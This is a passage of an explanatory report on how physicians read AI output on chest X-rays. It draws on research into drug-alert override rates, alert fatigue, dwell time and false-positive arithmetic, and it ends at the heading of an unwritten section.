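# Explaining AI chest X-ray results to physicians: what research on clinical alerts predicts

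## Who reads a chest X-ray and what the software shows them

A chest X-ray is a flat grey image of the heart, lungs, ribs and diaphragm. Physicians order one when they suspect pneumonia, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), fluid around the lungs or heart failure. Occasionally it shows a small shadow, called a nodule, that turns out to be cancer. The chest X-ray is the most common imaging exam in the United States, with about 70 million a year, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). Britain's National Health Service (NHS) takes more than 7 million a year, according to the government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*.

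Software now also analyses many of these films. In England it supports one chest X-ray in three, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an interview with the head of AI diagnostics at NHS England. Its output ranges from a reordered list to several paragraphs of prose. The more detailed forms include an explanation, meaning anything shown beyond the result to give the reason for it. Explanations take time to read, and hospitals already have evidence of how physicians treat on-screen text they didn't ask for. Hospital computers have shown warnings about drugs and doses for decades, and physicians override most of them.

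### One film, two readings

Suppose a man with a cough and a fever comes to an emergency department at nine in the evening. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, and the image goes into the hospital's archive. In many hospitals, no radiologist (a physician who specialises in reading medical images) will look at it before morning. The emergency physician opens the image, decides whether it shows pneumonia, and either admits the man or sends him home.

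*Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* (Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty, 2019) describes how a West Virginia hospital handled plain films overnight. From about 5 or 6 p.m. until 6.30 a.m., emergency physicians read the films alone and logged what they saw. A radiologist gave the final reading in the morning. The emergency physician on the day shift then recorded any difference between the two readings and graded it from 1 (nothing to do) to 4 (the patient must come back because of a serious risk).

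At teaching hospitals, a radiology resident (a physician still training in the specialty) often gives a preliminary reading at night, and the emergency physician acts on it. The staff radiologist's final reading follows minutes to days later, according to *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*.

The emergency physician's first reading therefore determines the treatment, and the radiologist's final reading becomes the official report. Over three years in West Virginia, the two differed on 1,044 of 16,111 films, 45.1% of which were chest X-rays, for an agreement rate of 93.5%. In two-thirds of the differences, the emergency physician did not see something the radiologist saw, most often an infiltrate, a hazy patch that can mean pneumonia. Only two differences, both small pneumothoraces, carried a risk of serious harm.

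The 93.5% figure is generous because it includes every film that both physicians called normal. Agreement looks much lower among films that the first reader called abnormal. Tranovich and colleagues cite a 2005 comparison in which emergency physicians read 817 chest films as pneumonia or possible pneumonia. Radiologists agreed on 52.3%, called 21.2% normal and saw another process in the rest. *Chest radiographs in the emergency department* gives a kappa of 0.40 for agreement between emergency physicians and radiologists, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Few of those misses did harm, since most were minor or the patient already had suitable follow-up. Radiologists are also an imperfect standard, because they disagree with one another about chest films and the emergency physician has examined the patient.

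Two kinds of physician read chest X-rays. Radiologists do it as their main work, writing reports for other physicians about patients they have usually never met. Non-specialists, such as emergency physicians, family doctors and junior doctors on a ward at night, read the film as one part of a consultation and need an answer they can act on in the next few minutes. A radiologist can check a mark on an image against thousands of remembered films, but a non-specialist may look exactly where the mark points and still not be sure what is there.

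In England, radiographers also report X-rays, so this report groups those who do with radiologists. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) covers ten regional networks that were installing AI for chest imaging, nine of them for X-rays. In seven of the ten, radiologists and radiographers shared the reviewing. One network planned to give access to the tool to all its doctors and to nurse practitioners.

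### Before, during or after the reading

Software can act before anyone opens the X-ray, by changing the image's place in the queue or preparing a report. It can also show marks beside the image while the physician reads, or withhold its result until the physician has formed an opinion.

The English networks trained staff to treat the AI as decision support only and to consult it after making their own assessment. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends the same order for trainees, arguing that a highlighted spot attracts extra scrutiny and tempts the reader to interpret it the way the algorithm did. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports an experiment that used this order with general practitioners and emergency physicians. Participants first judged a plain film, then saw the same film with the AI's annotation and answered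 whether they would order a CT scan.

It is harder to know whether people keep to that order in a busy department. Ramsay and colleagues did their fieldwork before most sites had started using the software, so they could record the instruction but not whether people followed it.

### What appears on the screen

The least detailed output is a flag that moves a film up the reading list. Eight of the ten English networks chose software that did this. Under the US regulation, reproduced on FindLaw, triage software notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive image is waiting, but it does not remove cases from the queue or mark a location on the image. The flag comes without a reason, so the radiologist has to work out what triggered it. Software that marks a location falls into another class, and eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lists separate classes for image analysers and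 for detection and diagnosis software.

A named finding with a score, such as "pneumothorax, 0.87", comes next, which shows the reader what to look for. The score looks like a probability but may not be one, so 87 of every 100 films that score 0.87 will not necessarily show a pneumothorax.

Some software also marks a location on the image with a box or overlay. In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared new uses for Qure.ai's qXR-Detect. It draws boxes round suspicious regions, and the company intends it for emergency and family physicians as well as radiologists. In September the agency cleared a similar tool, described in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026) describes a Spanish regional hospital that runs such software on emergency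 chest X-rays. Some systems show a saliency map instead of a box. This coloured overlay is meant to show which parts of the image most influenced the model's output, and it does not necessarily outline the disease.

Flags, named findings and boxes are all in routine use, but draft reports are not yet. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, explains that older software highlights a spot for the radiologist to write up, while newer models process the whole image and draft many of the findings as text. The FDA had authorised none of these newer tools by June 2026, although some American practices were using them in approved research studies. In late November, Harrison.ai still described its own tool as investigational in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

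South Korea's regulator approved a report-drafting product for chest X-rays in June 2026, as Kim (2026) reported in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*. Korean specialists had been cautious the year before. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports* surveyed twenty thoracic radiologists after they had reviewed 60 cases with a drafting tool. According to a summary by the blogger jryoungw, in *AI-based report generation*, they agreed in favor of using such tools only for health screening, with a radiologist validating each report, and did not reach that agreement for emergency rooms.

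Early results for AI-drafted reports are good, though some come from companies studying their own products. Aidoc, which makes a drafting tool called First Read, had outside radiologists grade finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found probably important discrepancies in 3.3% of chest X-ray reports written with the tool and 4.8% of those written without it (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). A trial in live practice at Northwestern University in Chicago measured a 15.5% gain in documentation efficiency with no loss of accuracy (Morton, *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*). In a smaller experiment, five radiologists read 758 X-rays and saved an average of 14 seconds on each (AuntMinnie, *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*).

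A draft report is long, but it does work that the radiologist would otherwise do, so it can save enough time to justify its length. Text that only gives reasons for a result does not save the radiologist that work.

The most detailed form of output is a written chain of reasoning. A language model might describe a patch in the lower right lung, consider whether it is fluid or infection, mention the sharp border and the patient's fever, and conclude that it is pneumonia. Unlike a draft report, which states findings, a chain of reasoning gives reasons for them. In 2026, this form is still used mostly in studies.

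### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of films with a condition that the software flags, and specificity is the share of films without the condition that it does not flag. A physician looking at a flagged film wants to know how likely the flag is to be right, which neither figure gives. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged films that have the condition. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all films that have the condition.

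Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads chest X-rays from 1,000 patients in one department, 100 of whom have pneumonia. It flags 90 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 without pneumonia, so half the flags are right. In a clinic where only 10 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the same software flags 9 of them and 99 of the others, so one flag in twelve is right.

Lung cancer on routine films is far rarer than that. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine films found 209 undiagnosed cancers, about one in 2,400. The true rate must be somewhat higher, since the analysis will have missed some cancers. At one in 2,400, the invented software would raise about 50,000 false flags in 500,000 films to find 188 cancers. For even one flag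 in ten to be right, its specificity would have to be about 99.7%.

Checking for many findings at once makes this worse. If a tool checks for ten findings, each with 95% specificity, and its errors are independent, about 40% of normal films will have at least one false flag. Draft reports can mention thousands of possible findings, and a DeepHealth executive told Palmer that developers therefore now have to aim for high specificity as well as high sensitivity.

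False flags take up radiologists' time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that "detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down" because somebody has to sort the true detections from the false ones. Palmer reports that this is why hospitals never put many such tools into use. The software doesn't have to be perfect, however. In the 2005 pneumonia comparison, the emergency physicians' own positive predictive value was 52.3%, taking the radiologists' readings as correct.

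### The warning at prescribing

Long before AI reached radiology, prescribers were complaining that their software gave too many warnings and that too few of them were useful. This software is a form of clinical decision support, which uses a patient's data to give a clinician an assessment or recommendation about that patient. AI that reads chest X-rays also fits this definition, though the most common example is much simpler.

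A physician types an order for clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a patient who already takes simvastatin to lower cholesterol. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, and the excess can damage muscle. The prescribing software checks the new drug against the patient's medication list, finds the pair in a table of known interactions and opens a box over the order. The box names the two drugs and usually adds a severity level and a sentence about the danger.

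This message is an alert, which decision support shows when a rule or model detects a condition. An alert is interruptive if the physician must answer or close it before going on. Here, the physician can choose another antibiotic, pause the simvastatin, or override the alert by dismissing it or not following its advice.

Drug warnings and the boxes that AI draws on chest X-rays both add a message to a task a physician is already doing, usually when there is no danger, and in both cases the designer must decide how much of the reason to show. But the alert research is closer to the work of emergency physicians than to that of radiologists. An emergency physician may close a drug warning and open an annotated chest X-ray within a few minutes at the same computer. A radiologist prescribes little, seldom sees such warnings, and spends the day doing the task that the AI is commenting on. It is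 therefore unclear whether research on prescribing warnings can tell us how much explanation a reader of chest X-rays will accept.

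## What alert fatigue is and what override rates measure

The override rate is a poor measure of alert fatigue, though people usually treat it as one. It is also the figure they quote most often from the alert research. A high rate can come from a physician who closes warnings unread, or from one who reads each warning carefully in a system where most warnings are wrong. To tell these apart, a study has to check whether the overrides were right, and most don't. A radiology department that counts how often its readers reject an AI's marks will have the same problem.

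### Counting overrides

The override rate is the share of displayed alerts that physicians dismiss or otherwise don't follow. If a physician sees 50 warnings and changes the order after five of them, the rate is 90%.

An override rate combines alerts that physicians rejected with alerts whose advice they followed in ways the prescribing software didn't count. For example, a physician orders clarithromycin for a patient on simvastatin, closes the warning, and tells the patient to stop the simvastatin until the antibiotic runs out. She has done what the alert was for, but the software logs an override. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and collected the reasons physicians gave for overriding. For drug-interaction alerts, common reasons included that they would monitor the patient or adjust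 the dose as recommended, both of which amount to following the advice. Other common reasons did reject the alert, such as that the patient already tolerated the combination or that the interaction didn't matter clinically.

### How high the rates are

The range usually quoted for override rates is 49% to 96%, from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006). In that review, Heleen van der Sijs and three colleagues found 17 papers on the subject published up to the end of 2004, only nine of which had numbers. The 49% is for alerts about definite drug allergies at a Boston teaching hospital, where the rate rose to 73% over five years. The 96% is for alerts about medium-severity drug interactions in Boston primary care. A few figures fall outside the range. For example, physicians at one hospital overrode only 27% of warnings about serious overdoses.

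Two newer reviews pool override rates for drug-interaction alerts and reach different averages. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combines 16 studies into an average of 90%, with a confidence interval of 85% to 95%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found an average of 79.8%, with an interval of 73.0% to 86.7%. Rates in their individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. In the 2024 analysis, I², which measures disagreement between studies, was 100%, its maximum, so practically all the spread came from real differences between hospitals and systems rather than chance. An average of such different studies depends on which ones the reviewers included, and a hospital can't use it to predict its own rate.

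Override rates have also risen in places. Psychiatry Online reports that physicians overrode 83% of allergy alerts in 2004 and nearly 88% in 2013. The increase could come from growing fatigue or from allergy lists that accumulate vague or mistaken entries over the years, which van der Sijs and colleagues count among the good reasons for overriding.

### Right and wrong overrides

An appropriate override is one that expert reviewers judge clinically right. In the studies that Poly and colleagues covered, the reviewers were mostly pharmacists and physicians, who agreed on criteria for each type of alert, read the patient's chart, and checked the reason for the override against guidelines. Two reviewers of the same override nearly always agreed (kappa 0.79 to 0.97). This is much higher than the kappa of 0.40 between emergency physicians and radiologists on chest films, but it shows only that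 the reviewers applied their criteria consistently.

Across the studies, 29.4% to 100% of overrides were appropriate, and for drug interaction alerts alone the range was 0% to 95%. In a study of hospital inpatients, Nanji and colleagues found that physicians overrode about three-quarters of the alerts. Reviewers judged about 40% of those overrides inappropriate, so physicians wrongly dismissed roughly 30 of every 100 alerts.

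An earlier study by the same group covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011. The table gives Poly and colleagues' figures for six of the study's eight alert types. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers thought were wrong.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a drug on the approved list | 85% | 57% | 37 |
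| Suggests a change for the patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Suggests a change for poor kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but about 6 in 100 of the allergy overrides were wrong, compared with 69 in 100 of the kidney overrides. A hospital that ranked these alerts by override rate would put approved-list suggestions first and drug interactions nearly last. If it ranked them by wrong overrides, drug interactions would come second.

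High override rates can also be nearly harmless. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports on a large teaching hospital where software raised 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions from 2019 to 2021, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists later reviewed overrides and thought a recommendation was necessary in only 3.2% of the cases they reviewed. One pair of blood thinners accounted for half the alerts, partly because the software checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period.

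Published numbers sometimes make it possible to separate overrides of correct warnings from overrides of false ones. Van der Sijs and colleagues describe a New York hospital that warned physicians about doses too high for patients with kidney disease. Physicians overrode 68% of all the warnings but only 48% of the correct ones, and it appears that 39% of all the warnings were false. Of every 100 warnings, then, 61 were correct, and physicians overrode about 29 of those. If they also overrode all 39 false warnings, the total is 68, which matches the reported rate. More than half of the overrides at that hospital were therefore probably physicians recognizing false warnings.

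Reviews can mislabel the share of alerts that were correct as the share of overrides that were appropriate. In a 2003 Boston primary care study, 36.5% of alerts were false, and the study's reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the decisions to override a valid alert, according to van der Sijs and colleagues. Poly and colleagues list the study's rate of appropriate overrides as 63.5%. That equals 100% minus the share of false alerts, so it appears to be the share of valid alerts.

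An alert can also be correct but useless, for instance when it warns of a risk the physician is already monitoring. The same problem can arise in radiology. *The rules of actionable reporting* describes an American scheme for marking reports whose findings call for action. When researchers applied it, 46% of emergency reports qualified and would have reached the emergency physician with an alert attached. Critics of the scheme worry that physicians would then miss the urgent reports.

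Wrong overrides hurt some patients. In three studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, patients had a drug-related injury after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Most of those injuries were not preventable, since some drugs cause harm even when the prescriber has chosen well. But three later studies in intensive care, which Poly and colleagues cite, linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries. Van der Sijs and colleagues conclude that only unjustified overrides are a safety problem, and add that cancelling an order because of an alert can also be a mistake.

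### Defining fatigue

Alert fatigue has no settled definition. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2016), a page from the US government's patient-safety agency, describes it as clinicians' tendency to ignore repeated alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues describe it as a mental state in which too many alerts have used up physicians' time and energy, so they ignore important alerts along with the rest. A testable definition is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. To find fatigue in this sense, researchers have to know which responses were appropriate, show that these declined, and rule out other causes.

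In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at physicians. Only one review defined fatigue in terms that a researcher could apply, although Ray and colleagues had expected the reviews to share a standard measure. Its definition relied on the number of alerts, which is a suspected cause of fatigue and so can't show whether anyone is fatigued. Twelve of the 22 reviews reported how many alerts physicians received, ten reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

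Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by how much physicians' rate of appropriate responses to alerts falls over time. A hospital would establish a baseline rate when the alerts are new, then look for a statistically significant, sustained fall, after allowing for other things that affect how physicians respond, such as a seasonal rush. They call the proposal hypothetical and say that researchers still have to check whether such falls go along with overload, distrust or loss of sensitivity to alerts.

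Having reviewers repeatedly judge a sample of physicians' responses is a better measure than the override rate, but it would be expensive. It also depends on a good baseline. Physicians already worn down by another hospital's alerts may show no further decline, and neither will physicians who rejected nearly everything from the first week.

Ray and colleagues also suggest that a fatigued physician would override every type of alert at a similar rate. Because the rates differ by type in the outpatient study in the table, they argue that the prescribers may instead have been selective and underestimated the danger of interactions. If so, the hospital should make the severity of an interaction clearer, and showing fewer alerts might not help. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a tired physician can still tell alert types apart at a glance.

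For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many recognised an alert by its title or colour and cancelled it without reading further, and they often did not feel fatigued by alerts they handled that way. Some found an alert useful even though they overrode it quickly, because it made them think for a moment. Others felt worn out by alerts they did read, because it took so much effort to work out what to do. A fast dismissal therefore doesn't reveal much about the physician's state of mind, which is a reason for caution with dwell time, how long a message stays open.

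### Too many alerts, or the same one too often

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, a physician has too many messages and too little time or attention to pick out the ones that matter. In desensitisation, a physician sees the same message repeatedly and stops reacting to it, even when there are few others. Overload calls for fewer and more relevant alerts, whereas desensitisation calls for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

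Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both using records from a network of community health centres in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, 112 family practice clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,203 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts.

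If overload were the cause, clinicians with more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. The researchers could not read a million alerts to judge which were uninformative, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

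Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the acceptance rate. The drop is relative, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% drop. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits accepted reminders about as often as the others.

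If acceptance drops 30% with each added reminder, more reminders can eventually mean fewer accepted. Physicians who accept 30% of reminders when they get one per visit would accept 21% with two and 14.7% with three. The number accepted per visit would rise from 0.30 with one reminder to 0.42 with two and 0.44 with three, then fall to 0.41 with four and 0.36 with five. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit, which is about where the number accepted peaks. This calculation assumes that extra reminders cause the drop and that the drop is the same size at every level.

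The study can't settle that, because it compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many reminders anyone got. Clinicians with many reminders also tended to have sicker patients. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit well with overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a patient characteristic, such as a long medication list, explains this result.

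Repeated overrides can also have a cause other than fatigue. The chance that a clinician would override a reminder the next time it appeared for the same patient was 87.9% if they had overridden it the first time and 51.9% if they had accepted it. Some of the clinicians who kept overriding were probably tired of the message. Others had already made up their minds about the patient, and reviewers might well have called their overrides appropriate.

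Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2%, though both groups used the same software in the same clinics. After adjusting for how ill their patients were, nurse practitioners were still more than four times as likely to accept an alert. Ancker and colleagues think nurse practitioners' shorter training in pharmacology may explain part of the gap. If people defer more to alerts on subjects they know less about, an emergency physician may well accept more of an AI's marks on a chest X-ray than a radiologist does.

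Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by looking at reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. If clinicians became desensitised, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only six new reminders had enough data, from 46 clinicians. One of them, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed this pattern, but more patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere late in the season, which would produce the same curve. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

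An earlier trial did find desensitisation. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) followed 178 physicians who received alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, their response rate fell by 2.7% in each period. Ancker and colleagues give the period as one week, but Health Data Management's *Study* gives it as two. Two weeks fits the reported figures better, because responses started at about 50% and were still at 35% in week 36. Eighteen falls of 2.7% would bring 50% down to about 31%, while 36 falls would bring it to about 19%.

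Physicians' referrals to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%, much faster than their responses to the alert. Some physicians may have run out of suitable patients, so the fall in referrals is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Embi and Leonard tracked a single message about one trial, which physicians at first answered half the time, so there was plenty of room for a decline. Ancker and colleagues studied six reminders, each for a different kind of care, in clinics where the typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year. Their study could have missed a modest decline. Repetition probably does reduce the response to some alerts gradually, over months.

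The evidence for overload is stronger but mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin in which expert reviewers judged which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. Because that study measured wrong responses and not just overrides, it is stronger evidence than a simple correlation between alert volume and override rates. However, van der Sijs and colleagues found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, although they had few studies to compare.

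Switching off irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate even if nobody changes how they respond to the remaining ones. At a children's hospital that Ancker and colleagues mention, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital switched off the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. This drop does not by itself show that they recovered from alert fatigue. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is also 86%.

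### What a perfect reader would override

The same reasoning applies to marks on chest X-rays. Suppose a detector looks for pneumothorax in 1,000 films, and 2% of the patients have one. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it flags 18 of the 20 films with a pneumothorax and 49 of the 980 without one, so 49 of the 67 flags are false. A reader who never makes a mistake or tires would override all 49, an override rate of 73%.

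Three other readers could work through the same 67 flags. The first is careless and dismisses 40 of the false flags and 9 of the true ones. The second dismisses all 67, and the third accepts them all.

| Reader | Override rate | Collapsed lungs dismissed | Right response to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 73% | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Careless | 73% | 9 of 18 | 73% |
| Dismisses everything | 100% | 18 of 18 | 73% |
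| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 of 18 | 27% |

The careless reader has the same override rate as the perfect one but misses half of the collapsed lungs that the software found. The reader who accepts everything has an override rate of zero, which a software vendor might like best, but sends 49 healthy people for further tests or unnecessary treatment. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a comparison of AI findings with radiologists' readings in clinical practice, identifies the worst case as a physician putting a chest tube into a patient who has no collapsed lung.

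The last column also shows a weakness in the measure that Ray and colleagues propose. When most flags are false, a reader who has stopped looking at them still responds correctly 73% of the time. A department using the measure would have to count the true flags separately, and because there are only 18 of them in 1,000 films, it would need many films to detect a decline.

A reader who overrode every false flag and no true ones would have an override rate equal to the share of flags that are false. For the pneumonia software in the earlier example, that rate is 50% in the department, where pneumonia was common, and 92% in the clinic, where it was rare. Those rates nearly span the often-cited range of 49% to 96%, even though this reader has no alert fatigue.

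In practice, radiologists reject many of the AI's marks. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, the AI alone produced 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists working with its help. For every 170 findings by the AI, the radiologists reported 100, so they must have rejected at least 70, or 41%. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* lists typical causes of false marks, such as the shadow of a nipple or shoulder blade, or a blood vessel that runs straight toward the viewer and appears as a dot. Radiologists recognise most of these at once. Non-specialists may not, and would then have a lower override rate because they accepted false marks.

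False marks take up readers' time even when readers correctly dismiss them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used software that detects bleeding in the brain. A third said the tool was not worth the time they spent reviewing its false alerts, and fewer than one in five thought false alerts were acceptably rare. How many false alerts people accept depends on what is at stake. A clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that "for things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable". Forty-nine false flags may therefore be acceptable if the software also finds 18 collapsed lungs, but may not be if it finds 18 old rib fractures.

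False marks add up when software looks for several findings at once. The earlier figure of 40% of normal films with a false flag assumed ten independent checks, each with 95% specificity. Multiplying 0.95 by itself ten times gives the 60% of normal films left unmarked. In 1,000 normal films, there would be 500 false marks, and 86 films would have two or more. Each detector would need a specificity of about 99.5% to bring the share of marked films down to 5%.

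The errors are not independent. One odd shadow can trigger both the nodule and pneumonia detectors, so the same 500 marks fall on fewer films. The reader would then be interrupted on fewer normal films but would have several marks to dismiss on each. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. If chest X-ray marks work the same way, readers would be most likely to reject a true mark on films with several marks.

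## Interruption and the seconds a warning gets

Some kinds of warning demand much more of a physician's attention than others. A physician must respond to an interruptive alert, such as the box about clarithromycin and simvastatin, before carrying on, but can keep working without touching a noninterruptive one. Noninterruptive alerts may appear at the side of the screen as a coloured flag or a line in a checklist. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes some that stay in an inbox until the physician opens them. A hard stop blocks an action until the physician meets a condition, such as getting a pharmacist's approval.

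An interruptive alert makes physicians stop what they are doing, even when one click closes it. A noninterruptive alert is easy to miss. A hard stop takes more work to get past and can delay treatment the patient needs. Hospitals don't always count the extra work. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a laboratory that made physicians phone if they wanted to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned to override only 3% of the alerts, and the laboratory avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. That figure includes materials and laboratory staff but not the physicians' time on the phone.

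### How long a warning stays open

McDaniel and colleagues timed 25,965 drug-interaction alerts and found that the median alert stayed open for 8 seconds. Most adults read about four words a second, so 8 seconds is enough to read about 30 words.

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed how long clinicians spent on the 75 most common interruptive alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. The alerts appeared 1.2 million times in 17 months to physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They closed 67% of the hospital alerts and 39% of the clinic alerts in under 3 seconds. The study left out drug-interaction alerts because the software couldn't time them.

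| Type of alert or response | Median in hospital | Median in clinics |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 2.4 s | 3.6 s |
| Asks for missing data | 2.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Points out a forgotten action | 2.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Billing and documentation | 2.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Patient safety | 5.2 s | 5.3 s |
| Any alert needing a typed or menu answer | 7.1 s | 6.0 s |

Patient-safety warnings made up 59 of the 75 alerts but only about 4% of the messages that appeared. One common non-safety alert read "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses." The safety warnings stayed open about twice as long as the others, so the kind of alert probably explains part of the gap between Duke's 2 or 3 seconds and McDaniel's 8.

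The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent 49 seconds a month on those in the hospital and 28 seconds on those in the clinics. Elias and colleagues conclude that reading time is unlikely to cause alert fatigue, because physicians complain bitterly about something that takes less than a minute a month. They suspect that the interruption is the problem. A physician who is entering an order has to stop, deal with the alert, and then remember which patient and which dose came next. Dwell time doesn't include that last step, because it ends when the alert closes. The researchers also cite evidence that interruptions contribute to orders for the wrong patient.

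This is an argument by elimination, since the study measured neither fatigue nor the time clinicians took to resume their work. The median also doesn't reflect the 5% of clinicians with the most alerts, who saw 41% of the total. They averaged 169 alerts a month and spent about 13 minutes on them. Drug-interaction alerts would add to that. Still, 13 minutes a month is little more than half a minute per working day, so the conclusion probably holds for them too.

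Some alerts take a lot of time. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) tracked two alerts at seven cancer clinics. One reminded staff to ask patients about smoking, and the other prompted clinicians to discuss quitting. Completing them took 53 and 50 seconds per visit, respectively, though some of that time probably went to talking with the patient. Postponing them took 52 and 67 seconds, so it saved little or no time. A postponed alert came back after ten minutes or when somebody reopened the patient's chart, and on average the alerts appeared more than twice before anyone completed them.

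### What dwell time can't show

Dwell time can show that a physician did not read a whole message. One of Duke's most common requests for missing data is 36 words long and takes about nine seconds to read. In the hospitals, half the alerts of that type closed within 2.1 seconds.

But a physician who has seen the same message fifty times doesn't need to read it again. During the Duke study, some clinics introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure that prompted clinicians to explain their plan. The median time it stayed open fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds from the third month on. Clinicians may have learned where to click, or they may have stopped thinking about the question, and the times fit either explanation.

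Physicians may also already know about the danger, in which case two seconds is enough time to dismiss the warning. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which physicians overrode 91.5% of interaction alerts but were already aware of 82% of the interactions.

A brief look at an alert can change a prescription. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert for outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. Clinicians acknowledged it after a median of 7 seconds, and the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. The study compared periods before and after the alert began, so something else could have caused the improvement. However, supportive care for the same illness, which the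 researchers tracked as a check, hardly changed (66% before and 71% after).

Eye tracking can show whether a physician is looking at an open alert, but not whether the physician understood it. For *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians’ Prescription*, researchers recorded how long physicians looked at each alert and how often their eyes moved between the alerts and the prescription.

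### Pop-up or sidebar

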